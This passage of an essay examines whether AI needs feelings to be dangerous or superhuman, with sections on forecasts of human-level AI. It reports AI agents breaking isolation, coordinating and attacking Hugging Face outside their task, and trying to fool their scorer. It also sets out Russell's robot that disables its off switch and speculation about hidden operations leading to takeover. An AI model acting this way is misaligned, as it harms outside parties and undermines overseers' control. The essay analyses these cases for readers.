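| The same role, using the same brain circuits and hormones | People and closely related animals |
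| The exact organisation of one person's neurons | That person |

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block presented a dilemma about how finely to describe a mind's functions. A coarse description attributes minds to things that surely lack them, a problem he called liberalism, while a detailed one denies minds to creatures that surely have them, which he called chauvinism.

The right level of description depends partly on why we want to classify the system. A doctor choosing a sedative needs to know about brain chemistry, because the drug acts on that chemistry and would do nothing to a language model. An engineer who wants to know whether an AI agent will become reckless when its options run out can ignore hormones and use the everyday role. The finer description doesn't make the coarser one wrong. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes this point with the example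 of money. Money consists of paper, metal and electronic records, but we still need prices to explain what people buy.

Not everything depends on our purposes, though. Once we have specified a task, whether a machine can do it is a matter of fact. And to know whether it is cruel to frighten a machine, we need to know whether it feels anything, which doesn't seem to depend on how we classify it. Chalmers thinks a description detailed enough to determine everything the machine could do would also determine what it feels. Seth suspects the description would also have to include the processes that keep a living body alive.

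## What does the disagreement imply for superhuman AI?

Fletcher concludes from his theory that we needn't fear an AI takeover. When Ohio State Alumni Magazine asked what he would tell someone terrified of one, he said that AI has no desires of its own and can't initiate actions: "If you don't want AI to do something, just don't prompt it." He added that AI can't make plans because it can't think in narratives, and that it won't replace entrepreneurs, leaders or scientists. Smith, who thinks nobody can model a mind mathematically, told Dormehl that a machine without a will can't have an evil will. On his view, we need to fear only the people who build and use the machines.

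These reassurances are partly about danger and partly about how capable AI can become. Superhuman AI can be narrow, outperforming the best people in one domain, as Go programs do, or general, outperforming them in nearly all cognitive work. Fletcher accepts that computers are better than people at symbolic logic, so he denies only the general kind. His inference runs roughly as follows:

1. AI feels nothing, so it has no goals.
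2. It has no goals, so it takes no initiative.
3. It takes no initiative, so it can't be dangerous by itself or outperform people in general.

Fletcher still thinks AI needs supervision. He compares it to pets, which we can't allow to run loose and bite people in the park.

### Goals without feelings

A goal can be something a system cares about, or something it works to bring about. A chess program has a goal in the second sense, because it picks moves that improve its chance of winning and picks different ones when its opponent blocks them. We usually need to know only what a program works towards to predict what it will do.

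A program can also adopt intermediate aims that nobody gave it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot could disable its off switch first, which would cut that risk to 1%, but the delay would create a 5% chance of finding the café closed. Its chance of success is 90% if it leaves the switch alone and about 94% (0.99 × 0.95) if it disables the switch. A robot that only maximises its chance of delivering coffee will therefore disable the switch, without fearing death. If the delay created a 10% chance of finding the café closed, the same robot would leave the switch alone.

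Fletcher could reply that the robot's goal isn't its own, because a person assigned it. That is true, but an employee also gets most of her assignments from other people and can still show initiative in carrying them out.

### Actions that nobody requested

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. The best-documented case happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

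Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

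These agents had been prompted to do something else. Each agent had to break into one piece of test software by using a particular flaw, and its instructions ruled out other approaches. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. They also assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

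Following Fletcher's advice would have prevented this only by keeping OpenAI from running the test. People use agents because they don't want to specify every step, and an agent that chooses its own steps may choose ones that nobody wanted.

The incident also counts against the claim that AI can't plan. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work further. The agents pursued a shared aim over several days and changed their methods when earlier ones failed, even though they sometimes coordinated badly, got in each other's way and put a great deal of effort into passing a check that didn't exist.

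None of this shows that the agents wanted anything in the way a person does. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that its models had no malicious intent and acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Some of their behaviour is harder to explain that way, because agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But OpenAI had trained agents to work together in other settings, and thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. It also found that agents adopted goals from one another's messages, which doesn't require any prior desire. Some agents wrote as if they were thrilled when they discovered the message board, but a model trained on human writing might well produce such words whether or not it felt anything.

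The scale of the attack is more certain than the motives behind it. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none about how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and found that these agents made mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

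The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances. One of them nevertheless writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that this could plausibly end in a takeover. A commenter on her post suggested that the system may simply be trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information can help it do so. If this is right, a system can be dangerous while pursuing only the goal people gave it.

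Fletcher thinks a great deal depends on whether computers can use narrative. He wrote in Nautilus that computers can't hatch schemes to take over the world, but that if they could do literature, they would be "the most powerful beings in the history of Earth". Anyone who accepts the second claim but doubts his argument about logic gates has reason to worry.

### When a missing capacity sets a limit

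Fletcher also concludes that AI can't be superior in general. He told Ohio State Alumni Magazine that AI is like a wheel. If we replaced our legs with wheels, we would move forward faster but could no longer climb stairs, kick or jump. The comparison is good, but a person in a wheelchair can reach the sixth floor by lift. Lacking a capacity limits performance only when the task needs what that capacity does and nothing else can do it.

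Even then, a lack may matter a lot or a little, depending on how abilities combine. Suppose we rate negotiators from 0 to 10 for empathy and for preparation. A machine gets 0 and 10, while a person gets 4 and 5. If success depends on the sum, the machine wins 10 to 9. If it depends on the product, the person wins 20 to 0, and no amount of preparation can help the machine. Even a partial substitute for empathy would raise the machine's score above zero in the second case.

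The critics' case is weakest in mathematics. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author felt, and AI systems have already proved new results. Feeling could matter more in choosing which problems and concepts deserve attention, since mathematicians often rely on a sense of beauty. But a machine might learn to predict which concepts will be useful, and nobody has shown that it would need feelings to do so.

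A negotiator has to estimate what the other side wants and how it will react. The Diplomacy program Cicero did this well enough to beat most of its human opponents. Anger can also help a negotiator, because the other side then believes she will reject an unfair offer even if accepting it would leave her better off. A program's owner could make the same threat credible by setting the program to reject such offers automatically. In a long partnership, people may want to deal with someone who will suffer if the agreement fails, but the company that owns the program could be liable for the losses.

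Military command is a harder case. The language models in Payne's war games showed some strategic skill but often failed to adjust to their opponents, and developers can't train an AI commander on thousands of real wars. Fletcher says Special Operations would never send AI out alone, but soldiers' current distrust doesn't show what later systems will be able to do.

Commanders also have to judge what will happen and how their own actions would change it. Fletcher thinks computers can handle only probabilities, which come from past data, while people can think about possibilities that have never occurred. Forecasting offers a partial test of this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but have more trouble with conditional ones, such as how the result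 would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Fletcher's theory would lead us to expect this kind of weakness. However, the researchers expect AI to improve gradually at conditional questions, and if it does, the weakness was a difference in degree.

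Leadership depends on status as well as skill. The guide's party may follow her along a dangerous ridge partly because she will be on it too. A machine that isn't at risk can't give them this reason to trust it, however good its route is. People might therefore refuse to accept a machine as their leader, in which case Fletcher would be right that AI won't replace leaders. But AI could still have great influence without holding any office, for example if the guide let a machine make all her decisions and led in name only.

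### Capable systems without restraint

If machines can outperform people without empathy or fear, they may also lack what keeps people from harming others. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. Someone with only cognitive empathy can manipulate people without being troubled by the harm. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warned in *Science Robotics* that AI could end up like this. They proposed starting with a machine that has a vulnerable body to look after, then getting it to treat harm to others as partly harm to itself.

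We can express a simple version of the idea as a reward:

*r* = change in the robot's own condition + *w* × change in the other person's condition

Suppose a robot could charge its battery by unplugging a patient's medical pump. The robot would gain 20 and the patient would lose 50. If *w* is 0.5, the reward is 20 − 25 = −5, and the robot leaves the pump alone. If *w* is 0.3, the reward is 20 − 15 = 5, and the robot unplugs the pump. Whether the robot unplugs the pump therefore depends on *w* and on how accurately it estimates the patient's loss.

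In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a related proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts. His reason was that a baby with its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

One objection is that empathy leads people to favour some individuals over others. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, people could move a sick child up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim to treatment. Nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective. Similar favouritism may have made the attack on Hugging Face worse. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", meaning the other agents, and this drew more of them into harming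 an outside company. Developers would have to make sure an empathetic machine cared about the right individuals, which is much the same problem as giving it the right goals.

Giving machines feelings would also create new problems. A robot that looks after itself may resist being switched off, and if it can really suffer, people will have obligations towards it.

Machines may not need feelings to show restraint. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report, a reader quotes an agent that called the attack malicious and decided not to take part. We don't know whether the agent felt anything. But its refusal was unusual, since more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack soon joined in. Developers would need to make such refusals much more dependable before relying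 on them.

### What would count against each position?

The positions in this dispute make very different predictions, and some make none about performance.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fletcher: logic gates can't run narrative | No computer will make original plans that work when information is scarce | A computer repeatedly does so in unfamiliar situations that its developers did not prepare it for |
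| Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model a mind mathematically | No machine will match human intelligence | A machine does most kinds of human cognitive work, even though nobody has equations for the mind |
| LeCun: text is not enough | Models trained only on text will stay below human level, but other machines may reach it | A model trained only on text reasons about the physical world as well as people do |
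| Functionalism: what a state does makes it the state it is | A machine with the right organisation would have a mind, but this could take any length of time | Two systems match in every relevant function, yet only one has the mental state |
| Searle and Seth: understanding or experience may need more than a program | Nothing definite about performance | No test of performance alone |

The last two rows are hard to test. Nobody has a way to detect a mental state that makes no difference to what a system does, so critics of functionalism have to rely on thought experiments. Functionalism doesn't imply that superhuman AI is near, or that anyone will ever build it.

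Fletcher's prediction is the boldest and the easiest to test, but only if he and his critics agree in advance on what counts as an original plan. Otherwise he can dismiss any success as the computer recombining old data. Hassabis's proposed test, in which a model has to arrive at general relativity by itself, would make that dismissal difficult. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the model's training data would stop at 1911.

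### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but the exact definition makes a big difference. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which FRI asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a specialist at the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median answer was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Lee contrasts this survey with the annual *State of AI Report*, which in October predicted "AGI 2027" without defining it, so it will be hard to say next year whether the prediction came true.

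Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* notes that in December 2025 he was still saying it was five to ten years away. He thinks AI still needs to learn continually from experience, remember better and reason more reliably, but he doesn't list emotion or narrative among the things it needs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, made the most aggressive of these forecasts to include a clear definition. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They count it as having arrived roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI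 that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the old pace. Even the group's most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would cause such a large speed-up by November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

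Recent forecasting results give some support to the optimists about capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and a group that underestimated progress over that period could still be right about 2050.

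LeCun expects progress to come from a different type of system than large language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers these models a dead end and left Meta to build world models, which learn how the physical world behaves. At the end of November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported the latest version of his argument. He argues that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that her eyes send her brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, for a total of around 100 terabytes. He says this is about as much data as all the text publicly available on the internet, and concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

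The arithmetic is roughly right, but the amount of visual data can't be what matters most. Children born blind receive none of it and still grow up to plan and reason as well as other people. They have touch, hearing and the ability to act, so LeCun may be right that a mind needs some contact with the physical world. His claim also applies to fewer systems than it used to, because many leading models now learn from images and by trial and error as well as from text.

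Of these forecasts, only LeCun's openly depends on a claimed difference in kind, which he draws between text-trained models and other machines rather than between machines and people. Experts on FRI's panel could choose a late date because they doubt that computers can ever think like people, or because they expect the engineering to be slow. Hassabis treats the remaining gaps as problems for researchers to solve.

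The AI Futures forecast depends on the difference between human and AI researchers being one of degree. One of its methods extrapolates "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and assumes that AI will keep improving at this until it overtakes the best people. Fletcher and Benveniste say that computers can't recognise which new ideas are good. If they are right, AI agents will run more and more experiments without getting better at choosing them, and AI companies will still need human researchers after 2027.
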